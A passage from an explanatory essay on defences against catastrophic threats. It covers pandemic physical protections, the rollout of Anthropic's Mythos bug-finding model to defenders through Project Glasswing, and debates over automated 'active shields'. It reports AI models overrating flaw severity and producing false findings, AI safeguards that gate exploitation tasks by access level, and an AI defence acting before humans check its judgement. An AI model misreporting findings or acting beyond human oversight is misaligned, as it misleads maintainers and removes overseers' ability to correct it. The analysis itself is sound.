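A thousand infections then lead to 900 more, then 810, and the outbreak dies out after about 10,000 infections in total. With either measure alone, it would have kept growing. In general, if the reproduction number without protection is R, people have to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of transmission to make an outbreak shrink. That is two-thirds when R is 3, but 93% when R is 15, about as contagious as measles.

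Patchy coverage can undo this. If each measure reaches only 60% of contacts, the two cuts shrink to 30% and 24%, and the reproduction number stays near 1.6. It is about 1.7 if the same 60% of contacts get both measures, as might happen if the best-run workplaces adopted both and the rest adopted neither. The outbreak would keep growing, but after ten rounds of infection it would be roughly 100 times as large at a reproduction number of 1.6, compared with 59,000 times at 3. Measures that don't bring the reproduction number below 1 can therefore still allow more time for a vaccine.

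In Vitalik Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, only 60% of people take precautions. If staying home when infected were the only precaution that helped, it would cut transmission by at most 60%, so the outbreak would shrink only if filtered air had already brought the reproduction number below 2.5.

### Reusable respirators

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity work at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), wants governments to stockpile elastomeric respirators, which are rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. His plan, *The four pillars*, puts the protection factor of a typical one above 100, meaning that less than 1% of particles get through. Some models also filter exhaled air. If two people wear these models, about one particle in 10,000 gets from one to the other.

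These figures apply to a mask that fits and stays on. Someone who wears it for 90% of the time they are exposed still breathes in about 11% of the particles they would have without it, so the protection factor falls from 100 to about 9. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie said people still needed to find out how well the masks fit after eight or ten hours.

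The masks cost up to about $50 each, and he is fairly confident that manufacturers could cut this to $10. Tests suggest a shelf life of 20 years, which at that price would make the cost 50 cents per person per year. The filters last about six months in use, whereas a health worker might use a disposable mask every day.

Most masks in the American stockpile are still disposable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts the stockpile at about 540 million masks in 2022. The country has about 50 million essential workers, so the masks would last less than 11 days at one per worker per day. Many states have also been throwing out masks bought in 2020 as they expire. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommends that the government start by buying 200,000 reusable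 respirators, enough for 0.4% of essential workers, for about $10 million. In August 2025, the only large order Snyder-Beattie knew of was from the Department of Defense.

It is unclear how willingly people would wear them. The Center for Health Security (2025) cites research showing that health workers in high-risk settings prefer them to disposable masks. Snyder-Beattie, who has good reason to promote them, says health workers dislike them because they look frightening and make it harder to talk. Both could be true if workers accept these drawbacks only when they feel in danger.

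### Ventilation and filters

Engineers measure ventilation in air changes per hour. One air change is enough clean air to fill the room once, whether from outdoors or through a filter. Complex Systems' *The economics of putting germicidal light in every room*, an interview with two people who sell ultraviolet lamps, gives typical figures of 0.5 an hour for a house, 1.5 for an office, and 10 to 20 for hospitals and aircraft. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends at least 5.

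If an infected person stays in a room where the air mixes well, the concentration of virus levels off at a value inversely proportional to the rate at which the air is cleaned. Raising an office from 1.5 air changes an hour to 5 would therefore cut the concentration by about 70%, ignoring natural decay and settling of the virus. Two people talking face to face would benefit less, because they breathe each other's air before a filter can clean it. Infection Control Today's *Fans, Filters, Rays, Ions* warns that people with measles or the Omicron variant of COVID-19 may release virus faster than ventilation or room air cleaners can remove it.

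The University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* reports a discouraging result from a trial, published in July 2026, that covered 1,158 residents in 91 English homes. Researchers randomly chose 47 homes to receive filters for one winter, with up to five in communal areas and one each in up to 16 bedrooms. Residents of these homes caught as many respiratory infections as residents of the other 44, and staff took as many sick days.

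But the filters may not have cleaned much air. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports that the researchers counted a home as compliant if its filters were in use at least 20% of the time. Staff mostly chose the lowest setting because of the noise, and one resident kept switching off the filter near him to save electricity. Two air-quality scientists separately calculated that the filters provided only one or two air changes an hour. A filter that provides two air changes an hour while running would average 0.4 if it ran 20% of the time.

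The trial is good evidence that giving filters to busy care homes doesn't prevent infections. It is much weaker evidence about whether cleaner air would prevent them, because nobody measured the air. The practical failure still matters, because permanent protection requires equipment to keep running through years when nobody feels threatened. Staff might tolerate the noise during a deadly outbreak, but only after someone had detected it.

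### Far-UVC light

Far-UVC lamps give off ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres. Drexel University's *Drexel Study Offers Design Tools for Safer Indoor Air* explains that this light disables airborne viruses and bacteria but does not penetrate living tissue deeply, so it may be suitable for occupied rooms. The lamps are also silent, which removes one reason for switching them off. *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months* argues that widespread lamps could halt an outbreak before anyone knew about it, whereas people put on masks only after they notice an outbreak.

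*Exploring Far-UVC* describes a 2022 laboratory experiment in which far-UVC lamps cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4%, equivalent to 184 air changes an hour. But it also says that nobody has conclusively shown the lamps to be safe and effective in everyday use.

The closest field evidence comes from an Australian trial of an older technology, ultraviolet lamps that shine towards the ceiling. Researchers installed them in common areas of four aged-care homes. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) reports 3.81 infections per zone per six-week period with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off. The researchers did not count this difference as a reduction. When they later pooled all the periods, they found 0.32 fewer infections a week.

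SAHMRI, the institute behind the trial, emphasised the better result in *Spotlight on technology to protect older Australians from respiratory infections*, which announces a 12% fall in viral respiratory infections. That figure comes from a pooled analysis that the researchers added afterwards, so the original comparison deserves more weight. Even if the lamps cut transmission by 12%, they would lower a reproduction number of 3 only to 2.6.

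Better evidence may come soon. In *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, Nix, Meeker and colleagues describe a randomised trial of far-UVC itself in long-term care homes. According to DecenTrialz's *Efficacy of Ultraviolet Germicidal Irradiation Devices to Reduce Respiratory Infections*, a French trial with a planned 1,200 participants was due to finish in June 2026. No results seem to have been published from either trial yet.

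People who want cleaner air disagree about whether to buy lamps or filters. Damon Binder, whose research contributed to Snyder-Beattie's plan, argued that filters were cheaper, based on a $2,500 lamp. Jeff Kaufman's *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* (2026) replies that a $500 lamp does slightly more. He estimates that this lamp provides about ten equivalent air changes an hour in a room of 30 square metres, far fewer than in the 2022 chamber but twice the CDC's target. Providing one air change an hour for about 11,000 hours then costs $53, the same as with the cheapest filter at full speed. But the filter is loud enough at that speed to make conversation difficult, so Kaufman also compares the lamp with a filter at half speed.

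| Room | Filter at half speed, per air change | Far-UVC lamp, per air change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m², ceiling 2.5 m | $106 | $53 |
| 240 m², ceiling 2.5 m | $848 | $230 |
| 240 m², ceiling 6 m | $2,035 | $316 |

The lamp has a bigger advantage in large rooms because its light travels further and reaches more air, while a filter cleans the same amount of air in any room. Binder has since added the cheaper lamp to his analysis, though he thinks Kaufman may exaggerate how much a filter loses at lower speeds. Filters also remove smoke and pollen, which gives people a reason to run them when no disease is spreading.

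The lamp figures depend on how many hours a day the lamps run. A lamp used for about six hours a day reaches 11,000 hours in five years. A lamp that ran day and night would reach 11,000 hours in 15 months, and by then it would have lost about 30% of its output.

Few buildings have far-UVC lamps yet. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) discusses a blueprint that presents the technology as a near-term tool and gives ten recommendations for overcoming regulatory and technical obstacles. Snyder-Beattie supports wider use and more research, but doesn't think the lamps could be everywhere within two years.

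### Sequencing for early warning

Stockpiled masks help only if someone knows when to hand them out. Metagenomic sequencing could provide a warning by reading the genetic material in a sample without looking for a particular microbe. It could therefore avoid the mistake health workers made in the 2026 Ebola outbreak, when they tested for the wrong virus. Sequencing is most valuable against a disease that spreads for a long time before causing symptoms, as HIV did for decades, because there would be no sick patients to alert hospitals.

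Snyder-Beattie's programme funds the Nucleic Acid Observatory. In August 2025, the Observatory was analysing wastewater from more than 20 American sites and testing swabs from people in the Boston subway. It found that influenza C, which doctors rarely test for, was about as common as influenza A in one Missouri city.

By the end of 2025, the observatory was expected to detect a new pathogen before it had infected 1% of a population. In a city of a million people, that could mean 10,000 infections, which Snyder-Beattie agreed was late. His target is 0.1%, for less than $100 million a year. If infections double every three days, reaching that target would give about ten more days of warning. But finding something ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as much sequencing, which he acknowledges is a weakness. He expects more traditional methods, such as testing hospital patients, to be better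 for containing most outbreaks.

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND, recommends sequencing 145 billion short fragments of genetic material a day from wastewater at ten major international airports, plus 16 million longer fragments from the noses of 10,000 volunteers.

The United States has not built anything like this. In August 2026, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) was still recommending a nationwide monitoring system and a dedicated fund to pay for it. OpenAI promised in its June plan to support sequencing, respiratory protection and clean-air technology, but gave no targets.

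### Could biology become defensible?

Snyder-Beattie accepts that attackers have a cost advantage in biology of perhaps 1,000 to one or more. But he points out that "offence-dominant" can also mean that the defender loses however much it spends. He thinks this was true of nuclear weapons before missile defence but isn't true of pathogens.

He illustrates the difference with ten people in ten connected boxes. If the attacker releases something into the first box, the defender may be unable to save that person but can protect the other nine by putting up walls between the boxes. Similarly, a pathogen has to enter a person's body to cause harm, and it has to spread widely to cause a catastrophe, which gives defenders a chance to detect it.

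This is why he thinks physical defences don't require governments to keep identifying new threats. Respirators protect against a wide range of airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has identified. If governments instead developed a vaccine for each of the most dangerous pathogens, they could never be sure that their list was complete. Once a country has enough respirators, it mainly has to replace those that wear out. It can also start building its supply before a dangerous capability appears, so a programme that takes three years isn't necessarily too slow.

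His plan has four parts: respirators, protected buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. He thinks the United States could stockpile 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, and that the first three parts together might cost less than $1 billion. Essential workers would wear the respirators to keep power, water and hospitals running while most other people stayed at home. The aim is to allow time for medical countermeasures. Even a vaccine ready in 100 days could be too late by itself, since Omicron infected roughly 80% of China's population within six weeks.

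The three-part plan would cost little by the standards of national security spending. Snyder-Beattie estimates that the United States spends about $10 billion a year on missile defence, and the whole plan would cost about as much as five weeks of that. He may be underestimating the cost of storing and distributing so many masks, but the plan would still be affordable if that cost were several times higher.

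Patel and colleagues also conclude that physical defences are plausible, even against a lethal disease that spreads quickly. They recommend reusable respirators for all vital workers and enough equipment to provide 2.5 equivalent air changes an hour in every vital workplace. However, they assume a nearly ideal response, in which officials act fast and most of the public complies. Their study supports the view that the equipment could work, but doesn't establish whether people would use it well enough.

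Snyder-Beattie doesn't treat the plan as a substitute for prevention, which he calls "Plan A". When he described the plan in 2025, most of his programme's budget went to prevention.

### Uptake, upkeep and unequal coverage

In response to doubts about compliance, Snyder-Beattie argues that people would wear masks properly if infection meant certain death. He notes that South Korea contained SARS, which was about ten times as deadly as COVID-19 and prompted a stronger response. This argument is persuasive for the deadliest diseases, but less so for one that kills 2% or 3% of the people it infects. Such a disease could kill huge numbers of people while many remained willing to risk infection.

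Fear also comes too late to get equipment into buildings, because owners have to pay for filters or lamps before an outbreak. Much of the benefit goes to people their visitors would otherwise have infected. Someone then has to keep the equipment running for years. Kaufman says people unplug noisy filters, and he recently found one unplugged. Respirators in a warehouse need far less upkeep, which is a strong reason to buy them first.

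Unequal coverage can let an outbreak grow even when the average reproduction number is below 1. Suppose a city has two equal halves that rarely mix, with a reproduction number of 0.5 in one and 1.3 in the other. The average is 0.9, but the outbreak keeps growing in the second half and can keep spreading to the first.

Differences between countries could be much larger. A reader in Nigeria told Kaufman that even the cheaper lamp costs about ₦650,000 there, more than nine months' pay at the minimum wage. Kaufman suggested a filter for about ₦120,000, partly because it would also remove dust and pollution, but that is still nearly two months' pay. Respirators are more promising. Supplying a billion essential workers worldwide with a $10 respirator each would cost $10 billion, or $500 million a year over 20 years.

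### Beyond person-to-person spread

The threshold this strategy relies on applies only when people infect one another. If they catch a disease from soil, water or dust, protecting one person does little for anyone else. Everyone exposed needs protection, and a defence that covers 60% of them leaves the other 40% at full risk.

Masks also do less in this case. Two people in respirators get a combined protection factor of 10,000 because one mask filters the air going out and the other filters the air coming in. When the pathogen comes from contaminated soil, only the wearer's own mask filters it, so the factor is only 100, and Snyder-Beattie is less confident that this would be enough. People would also need somewhere safe to take the mask off to eat and sleep. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for their whole populations, but these would hold only about 0.2% of the world's people.

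Snyder-Beattie hopes that people could improvise such protections. About 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter, and he suggests that a guidebook could show people how to convert a building within two weeks. He also wants researchers to study glycol vapours, which kill microbes in the air and which he considers very safe to breathe. The vapours can reduce live microbes about 10,000-fold in a sealed room, but he expects only about a 30-fold reduction in a real building, where fresh air keeps carrying the vapour away. He says most of this has been shown to work only in theory.

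None of this would protect crops or livestock. Snyder-Beattie concedes that the problem would be much harder if a pathogen attacked agriculture as well as people, as some scientists fear mirror bacteria could. Households can't stay indoors for long if farms are failing, and farm workers can't do their jobs from home.

The RAND recommendations reflect how much less prepared the world is for a pathogen that persists in the environment than for a fast-spreading human disease. Patel and colleagues tell governments what to stockpile for the human disease, but for the environmental pathogen they recommend building prototype safe zones and answering basic questions about how well shelters and protective suits work.

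## What happened when software defenders got the technology first?

Most of the biological protections described above have never faced a deliberate attack, and many exist only as plans. Software defenders, by contrast, have fought attackers daily for decades, and twice they have had to adapt to a powerful new way of finding flaws. Nobody controlled who got the tools the first time, but the second time, in April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start.

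### The first automated bug-finders

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss the earlier case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see whether it fails. Anyone, including criminals, could download such tools for free, yet they came to be used mainly for defence, and defenders paid for much of their development.

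Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders had a built-in advantage because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. A company can search its own code before releasing it, while an outsider may have only the finished product. Companies also began paying people who reported flaws, browsers and operating systems became safer, and developers got better at issuing patches.

The transition was still painful. Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the balance was briefly "completely upset" and that government action could plausibly have reduced the harm.

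This history shows that a tool available to everyone need not favour attackers. But its worst episodes came from how malicious software spread over the early internet, so they are weak evidence about the effect of bug-finding tools. The victims could also recover, since a shopping site that goes down can come back the next day. A fuzzer finds bugs but mostly leaves people to work out how to exploit them, whereas the newest AI models can do much of that work too.

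### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not plan to release it generally. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), selected organisations would instead use the model to secure important software before attackers had anything similar. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to groups working on open-source security. Anyone can read and reuse the code of open-source software, and volunteers often maintain it.

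In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The adaptation buffer was near the short end of that range. In early November Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download, and it rivals Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview. The first partners therefore had about seven months before a model of this class was publicly available, and those who joined in June had about five.

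The size of this head start depends on how much better the model was than what attackers already had. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses finding flaws and exploiting them separately. On about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much money behind the search. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, but only one was real, and it was minor. Epoch AI thinks the clearest benefit for defenders was fewer false alarms,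 which saved people time. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

If Epoch AI is right, keeping the model away from attackers may have mattered as much as giving it to defenders. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, and they already had tools that did this well. Attackers also have to exploit those flaws, and the new model stood out for its ability to do that.

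In the first month, most partners found hundreds of serious flaws each, and all the partners together found more than 10,000, according to the May update in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

By October the total was much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own search of open-source software had added 5,500. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical severity. Only some partners answered the survey that produced their figures, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate could be too high, because partners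 with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer.

### How many flaws have developers fixed?

Nobody outside the partner companies can say how many of their flaws they have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that a company such as Microsoft or Cisco can find and repair a flaw in its own product without the flaw ever appearing in Anthropic's public figures. Mozilla's 271 repairs suggest that a well-staffed developer can move quickly. Anthropic's business customers were also fast, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes their speed largely to the fact that they were repairing their own code.

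Open-source software is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) has the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) has those for November.

| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that had received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
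| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reports with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The proportion of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled. Over these five months, maintainers received between six and seven new reports for every flaw they patched.

The real backlog may be smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, often at the maintainers' request, and some are probably false alarms. Other reports were only days or weeks old. But many more findings had not reached maintainers. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate findings by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after this review. Anthropic says human checking now limits the pace.

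Repair is slow as well. In May Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had told them about. The average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it understates the typical wait. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them since early September, and calls the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen found that VulnCheck had counted only entries marked "fixed" in one list, which leaves out many patches that maintainers have released. On Anthropic's broader count, the number of patched flaws rose by 208 between early September and November, to 629.

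VulnCheck's other criticisms hold up better. By November Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. An earlier VulnCheck analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools can probably find them too, so waiting a long time to report them is dangerous as well as wasteful.

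Garrity also found that Claude overrates the severity of flaws. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers agreed on that level for only 51.3%. Inflated ratings make it harder for an overworked volunteer to know what to fix first. Curl's maintainers later received a larger batch of reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that became public, they rejected 19, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. In late October the project stopped handling less serious reports privately, citing an "avalanche" from all sources.

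In the ten-flaw model, defenders win once they have found nearly all the flaws. Curl may be fairly close to that point, since an intensive search found little of importance, but most software has had far less scrutiny.

Checking findings before reporting them would help maintainers, but the finder would have to do the work instead. Cornelißen runs a small AI search service that tests every finding before reporting it, and developers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. That is far above Anthropic's 12%, but the service covers only 15 projects. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, which could pay for more of this checking. Partners also use AI to write patches, but The Hacker News cites research by two security companies showing that such patches can introduce new risks, so people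 have to review those too.

### Why a fix can take so long to reach users

A patch protects only the people who install it. Defenders have to find the flaw, developers have to write and release a fix, and users have to install it. Each step takes time, and Glasswing mostly shortened the time needed to find flaws.

By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The extra time is for users to update. But attackers also learn from a patch's release that older versions have a weakness, and they can try to exploit it before users update.

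Suppose half of the users who still need a patch install it each week. After one week 50% remain exposed, and after four weeks about 6% do. If AI cuts the time an attacker needs to prepare an attack from four weeks to one, eight times as many users are still exposed when it comes, even though developers and users are no slower than before.

Large software companies are in the best position to win this race. They own the code, employ people to repair it, and can often send updates straight to users' computers. A hospital buys programs and equipment from many suppliers and has to wait for each one to release its updates. It then has to check that an update won't disrupt a machine patients depend on, and it can't always switch the machine off to install the update. A school or a small firm may have nobody whose job is to do any of this.

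Kapoor and Narayanan say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are most at risk. They call programmes such as Glasswing "important but insufficient", and want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in places that cannot do it themselves.

Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the best tools. Glasswing had roughly 200 members, about 0.1% of that number, but its reach was wider than this share suggests because many members make software that a great many others use. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. A large supplier's fix can also protect a small clinic outside the programme, if the clinic's computers install it.

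Wider access to the tools has come with conditions. In June Anthropic announced that it would make Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class models, more broadly available. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities.

Since October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access. In a test of one model on 50 simulated tasks, the safeguards blocked all 50 for people without approval and 46 for those with the lowest level of access. At the middle level they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Legitimate defenders can therefore get nearly everything the model offers, but only if they have a security team that can justify the access, and the organisations furthest behind often don't.

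Organisations can still take precautions that don't depend on any particular patch. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and thorough logs of network activity. These are software's nearest equivalent to standing protection, because an organisation can adopt them before anyone finds the flaw an attacker will use.

### Have attacks increased?

The best measure of attackers' activity comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by roughly two-thirds, from about 11 to about 18. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures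 are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts Google's growth figure at almost 100%, presumably from a different comparison. Total disclosures also more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in zero days. They suggest that criminals may find AI more useful for exploiting flaws that developers have already announced and patched than for discovering new ones. If so, the danger has grown most in the time between a fix's release and its installation, when early access to a bug-finding model helps defenders least.

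By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited only two of them. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a similarly low rate for AI-discovered flaws in general. The article also included a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping research more than exploitation.

The figure of two in 442 fits a successful programme about as well as an overhyped one, though VulnCheck treats it as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Low rates are normal. More than 25,000 flaws became public in January, July and August alone, so the 141 that Google counted are less than 0.6% of the total for the eight months. The rate would also be low if defenders were finding and repairing flaws before attackers got to them.

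Google's figures count exploited flaws, and one flaw might affect a handful of victims or millions. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without Glasswing. The count also stops in August, more than two months before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it covers only the period when defenders still had their head start.

### When publishing a weakness helps

Glasswing relies on the old computer security practice of telling developers about a flaw first and everyone else later. Shevlane and Dafoe, whose 2020 paper supplied the earlier example of master keys, asked when this practice makes people safer. Publishing a flaw helps attackers if they can exploit it and would not otherwise have found it. It helps defenders if someone can find a fix that works and can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, and Shevlane and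 Dafoe warned researchers in other fields not to assume it would be the same as in software.

A simple example shows why the speed of the remedy matters. Suppose a few criminals secretly know about a flaw and, without publication, would use it to break into ten systems a week for a year, or 520 in total. Publication lets more criminals join in and raises the rate to 100 a week, but it also prompts a fix that ends the attacks. If every user has the fix after two weeks, there are 200 break-ins, 320 fewer than without publication. If the fix takes more than about five weeks to reach everyone, publication does more harm than good. If it takes 343 days, as the first COVID-19 vaccine did, there are about 4,900 break-ins, over nine times as many as without publication.

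| What decides the outcome | Typical software flaw | Dangerous pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn of it anyway? | Often, because they can search the same code with similar tools | Less often, because the work takes rare skills |
| Is there a complete remedy? | Usually, since a patch can remove the flaw | Not always, since some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against |
| How long does the remedy take? | Often days or weeks | Many months for a new vaccine |
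| How does it reach people? | Over the internet, often automatically | One person at a time |

On every row, the case for secrecy is stronger in biology than in software, though there are exceptions. During a natural outbreak the pathogen is already spreading, so publishing its genome gives attackers little new information and lets vaccine developers start work, as Moderna did in 2020. But publishing a new way to make a pathogen more dangerous would inform attackers at once, and defenders might have no remedy for a year or more.

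The same difference limits how far biologists could copy Glasswing. They could use early access to a model to prepare for an outbreak, but they couldn't patch people as developers patch software. Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic about biology because an attacker there also needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill, all of which a society can make harder to get. But those measures block other steps in an attack and do not fix the biological weakness.

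Some software has the same problem as biology. If a hospital relies on a scanner whose maker no longer issues updates, publishing a flaw in the scanner informs attackers without giving the hospital a fix. The hospital can disconnect the scanner from the network or replace it, if it can afford to.

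## What changes when the countermeasure is itself a capable AI?

A software patch or an air filter can fail, but it can do little other harm. People who hope that good AI will protect the world from bad AI usually want a more active defence, one that watches for attacks, judges what is happening and responds, perhaps before anyone can check its judgement. Such a system would have to be powerful to beat a capable attacker, so it could do serious harm if it went wrong. Engineers were already arguing about this problem in the 1980s.

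### Active shields

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) worried about replicators, molecular machines that could copy themselves and spread, though nobody has built one. He proposed an "active shield", an automated defence that would fight dangerous replicators much as white blood cells fight germs. A fixed wall might hold back small replicators, but he thought no wall could withstand large-scale organised malice.

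Drexler expected the threat to come first, because dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than shields, and shields would require the same technology that made the replicators possible. So whoever developed the technology first, the "leading force", would have to contain it. Engineers would work in sealed laboratories, where they could pit threats and shields against each other. Drexler imagined automated design systems working a million times faster than people, so that one year's lead would equal a million years of engineering.

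The plan therefore starts with prevention, and it depends on one group having an overwhelming temporary lead. Drexler expected AI systems to check one another, as the branches of a government do. But he thought a stable balance between rival powers was too much to hope for, because falling even one day behind might be fatal.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, replied in Wired (2000) that such a shield would itself be a grave danger. He saw no way to rule out "autoimmune problems", in which the shield would attack the living world it was supposed to protect. He saw similar problems with shields against dangerous robots and engineered organisms. He thought they would come too late, and that developing them would have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat. He concluded that people should give up some kinds of research altogether, which he called relinquishment.

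The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that abandoning whole fields would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to people such as terrorists. He preferred narrow bans, for example on machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He offered computer viruses as a test case, estimating that the harm they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks. In a lecture published later in Kurzweil (2006), he answered the autoimmune objection by saying that people do get autoimmune diseases but would not last long without an immune system.

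That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a defence must be perfectly safe, but it does not show that a particular shield is worth building. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without a shield, and a shield would remove nine-tenths of that risk. If the shield has a 0.5% chance a year of causing a catastrophe itself, the total falls to about 0.6%. If its own risk is 2%, the total rises to about 2.1%, more than double the risk without a shield. Neither Joy nor Kurzweil had any way to estimate these numbers.

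A planet-wide defence also differs from an immune system in that its failure could harm everyone, and there would be only one planet on which to test it. When an immune system attacks its owner, one person falls ill, and evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to weed out the worst designs.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann tried to keep Drexler's idea without putting one group in charge. They propose a "mutually-watching system of watchers", which would act immediately against any watcher that malfunctioned. Its makers would design it in the open, and several parties would have to deploy it at the same time. It would also need computers far more secure than today's, and they are pessimistic about getting them. They think most of the necessary techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but that nobody wants to rebuild a multi-trillion-dollar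 industry around them.

### Defences that did harm

Nobody has built an active shield, but several ordinary defences have hurt the people or systems they were protecting.

Oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus. It is cheap and easy to give, and vaccinated children can pass the weakened virus to others, who may also become immune. Vaccination has cut cases of wild polio by more than 99% since 1988, when there were an estimated 350,000. But where too few people are immune, the weakened virus can circulate for months and regain its ability to paralyse. In 2020 there were more than 1,000 cases of paralysis from vaccine-derived viruses, compared with 140 from wild ones.

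Withdrawing part of the vaccine also led to outbreaks. In 2016 health authorities removed type 2, one of the three virus types, from the oral polio vaccine used worldwide, because wild type 2 had disappeared and the vaccine strain was causing most of the vaccine-derived outbreaks. But the vaccine strain was still circulating in some places, and fewer young children were now immune to it. Health workers fought the new outbreaks with a type 2 vaccine that sometimes started more of them. By 2024 these outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,000 children.

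The second case began in August 2003, when a worm called Blaster was spreading among Windows computers. About a week later, somebody released another worm, Welchia, which got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia cleaned up some machines, but its search for new ones generated so much traffic that it clogged networks, disrupting Air Canada's check-in and an internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

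On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to software that detects intruders. The software had deep access to Windows, so the fault crashed entire computers. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows machines, fewer than 1% of the total, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. The software's benefit is harder to measure because nobody knows how many break-ins it has prevented. CrowdStrike reported keeping about 97% of its subscription business in the following months, so most customers evidently still thought the software was worth having.

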